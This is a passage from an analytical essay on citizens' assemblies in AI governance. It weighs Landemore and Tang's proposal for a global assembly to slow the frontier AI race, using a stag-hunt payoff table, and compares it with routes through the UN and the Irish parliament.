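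Organisers can't fully satisfy both Sloane and Lafont just by adjusting an assembly's power, because reducing it makes the assembly more likely to serve as cover, while increasing it means bypassing more people. Ireland found a way around this problem when it considered changing its abortion law. A citizens' assembly recommended changing the constitution in 2017, a parliamentary committee examined its proposals, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in a 2018 referendum. The assembly influenced the question put to voters, who made the decision themselves. Lafont accepts uses like this, in which a mini-public informs or challenges the wider debate.

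### Leaving AI to existing institutions

In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to the call for wider participation itself. Parliaments, courts and regulators already make rules for powerful technologies, so new forums partly duplicate them. Participation also takes time and money, which some people can spare more easily than others. Himmelreich would rather improve the democratic quality of existing institutions, including the agencies that carry out the law.

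This argument is persuasive for decisions that a legislature is already making, but less so where none of these institutions is deciding. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, complains that a few executives and officials make high-stakes choices about AI in private, without political accountability. A parliament could in principle write rules about a chatbot's memory or tone, but it's hard to see why it should, and a forum that advises the company on such matters takes nothing away from parliament.

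Himmelreich's objection becomes stronger when an elected government has made a decision. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026. Between 55% and 77% of American adults said that AI is moving too fast or should slow down, but the Trump administration has rejected a slowdown. An assembly that reached the same conclusion as the polls would tell the administration little new. It could work out which kind of slowdown people would accept, and Frazier (2026) argues in *Citizens’ Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indicators on such questions. But it would have no authority to overrule an elected president, even if AI wasn't the main issue in the election.

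### Can the public judge advanced AI?

After deliberating, many participants in Meta's 2023 forum still knew little about how language models work, so a sceptic might reasonably doubt that the public can judge far more capable systems.

The August 2026 essay on what assemblies should decide proposes dividing the work so that assemblies judge what society values and how much risk it will bear for those values. These judgments don't normally require members to diagnose an urgent technical problem, so an assembly's slowness is an advantage.

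The division isn't always clear-cut. Suppose experts tell an assembly that a new system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe and would bring important medicines five years earlier. Members might accept that risk but reject a 10% risk, so their verdict would depend on an estimate they can't check.

Assemblies could avoid some of this by stating a condition instead of a verdict, such as "no release if independent evaluators put the risk above this level". The condition would still apply if the estimate changed. It wouldn't help much if evaluators disagreed by a factor of a hundred, but ministers would have the same problem, since few of them can check the estimates either. The public's lack of technical knowledge is a good reason not to ask assemblies whether a safety technique works, but a weaker reason to let companies decide how much danger everyone else should accept.

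### A global assembly on the pace of AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for slower AI development and promised independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to Anthropic's systems. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) adds that Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also backed the idea, though none of Amodei's rivals helped work out the details.

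Eleven days after Amodei's call, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argued that such agreement isn't enough to stop a race. Labs compete with one another inside a larger competition between the United States and China, and American labs use the larger one as their main excuse for resisting regulation. Landemore and Tang's solution is a citizens' assembly. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

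1. Each lab and each government would rather slow down together than race.
2. Each one races because it fears that the others would not slow down.
3. The fear would lose its force if everyone could verify the others' restraint and a witness whom all sides trusted could vouch for it.
4. Evaluators whom the labs engage, and who judge by the labs' own thresholds, can't be that witness.
5. An assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of labs and governments can be.

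Therefore, an assembly could help to slow the race without a world authority to enforce the slowdown.

Premise 1 makes the race a "stag hunt", after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but any hunter can leave to catch a hare. They all prefer the stag, and settle for a hare only if they doubt that the others will stay. Invented payoffs for a lab with one rival illustrate this.

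| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab slows down | 4 | 0 |
| Lab races | 3 | 2 |

If the lab thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, it can expect 4*p* from slowing down and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Assurance can therefore change the lab's decision by raising *p*, without anyone forcing it.

The result depends on racing alone being worth 3. If it were worth 5, because the winner would dominate the industry or the world, racing would bring 2 + 3*p*. That is more than the 4*p* from stopping for every possible *p*, so the lab would race even if it were certain that its rival would stop. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, and no witness could help. Donald Trump seems to see it this way, since Hendrix quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI, wins". Landemore and Tang reply that a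 temporary lead isn't worth much if the race might ruin everyone, including the leader. They may be right, but premise 1 is about what the players believe. Persuading Washington and Beijing that the danger is real is a different task from assuring each that the other will stop.

Assurance is also harder with more rivals. If a lab has five rivals, and each has an independent 90% chance of slowing down, the chance that all five do is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, which is below the two-thirds the lab needs.

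#### Would both sides trust the witness?

Premise 5 is the least secure, because formal independence doesn't make an assembly credible to governments that distrust each other. If an assembly's 200 members were chosen in proportion to the world's population, about 34 would live in China and eight in the United States. American officials might worry that the Chinese government could pressure the Chinese members, and Chinese officials might distrust the experts who briefed the assembly.

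Members also couldn't verify a lab's conduct themselves. They would depend on evaluators with access to secret systems, so a government that distrusted the evaluators would have no reason to believe the assembly. The proposal looks more plausible if the assembly sets the thresholds and trained inspectors report on whether labs respect them. That would address the complaint in premise 4 about labs judging themselves, and the public would decide how much risk is acceptable, leaving the technical question to inspectors. But governments would then rely mostly on the inspectors for assurance, and would still have to agree on who they should be.

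Of the four conditions, a verdict on pace could rule something out and rank safety against speed. The difficulty is with the other two. The people able to act are a few executives and two governments, none of whom would have to obey. Nobody could set up a world assembly quickly either, as Landemore recognised a month before the joint proposal. In the August essay on giving everyday people a say, Landemore feared that there might not be enough time for a full global process and suggested three tiers:

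- The companies' own AI models would consult people around the world and produce a draft statement within months.
- People would then discuss the issues with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct the draft.
- National and local assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, change or replace the text.

The result would have roughly the same standing as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but governments and campaigners invoke. States that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chips.

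Speed and independence conflict in this plan. The quick tier would rely on companies whose conduct the September assembly would help to judge, and on models that, by Landemore's account, tend to compress the world's moral diversity. The independent tier would take years, and in the meantime a lab could cite the quick consultation to deflect criticism, which is Sloane's worry. If the global assembly gained real influence, Lafont's objection would apply to billions of people who had never heard of the assembly.

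### Working through the UN or a parliament

The idea of a world assembly on AI isn't new. Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern the AI revolution*, had already argued for choosing citizens by lottery. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, hoped that such an assembly could counter national competition, and reported that organisers were setting one up with an initial focus on climate. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, DemocracyNext doubted that global proposals would deliver what they promised, and argued for local and regional engagement.

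The Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign whose supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute and Missions Publiques, aims to combine the two levels by making community assemblies and global deliberation a regular part of international AI governance. Connected by Data, a British organisation that campaigns for public involvement in decisions about data, runs its interim secretariat. An earlier Connected by Data report, which The Living Library summarises, offered five models, including a citizens' review of AI summits and scientific reports, an independent global assembly, and a series of dialogues around the world.

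In July 2026 the campaign published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and by September it was holding workshops to design a toolkit for community assemblies. Compared with Landemore and Tang's proposal, this approach has a definite recipient and can start small. But the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue to build shared agreement among countries, not to regulate companies. A recommendation could reach every government without obliging any of them to act. If the toolkit lets each community choose its own questions, their answers will also be harder to combine into one message.

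An Irish parliamentary committee has twice called for a national citizens' assembly on AI, which would have the opposite strengths. It could not set the pace of AI development in California or Beijing, and European Union law limits what Ireland can decide alone. But within those limits, its recommendations would go to a parliament that can pass laws, raise taxes and call referendums, and that has acted on assemblies' recommendations before. An Irish assembly could usefully advise on AI in schools and hospitals, on support for workers who lose their jobs, or on data centres, which use about a fifth of the country's electricity. Himmelreich's objection would also be weak, because an existing democratic body would be asking for the advice.

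The committee's repeated call for an assembly is only a recommendation, and parliament would have to set up the assembly and agree on its remit. A broad remit such as "the future of AI" would invite visions that no Irish minister could carry out. A narrow remit about public services would produce more usable proposals, but might not let members say whether they want the future those services are preparing for.
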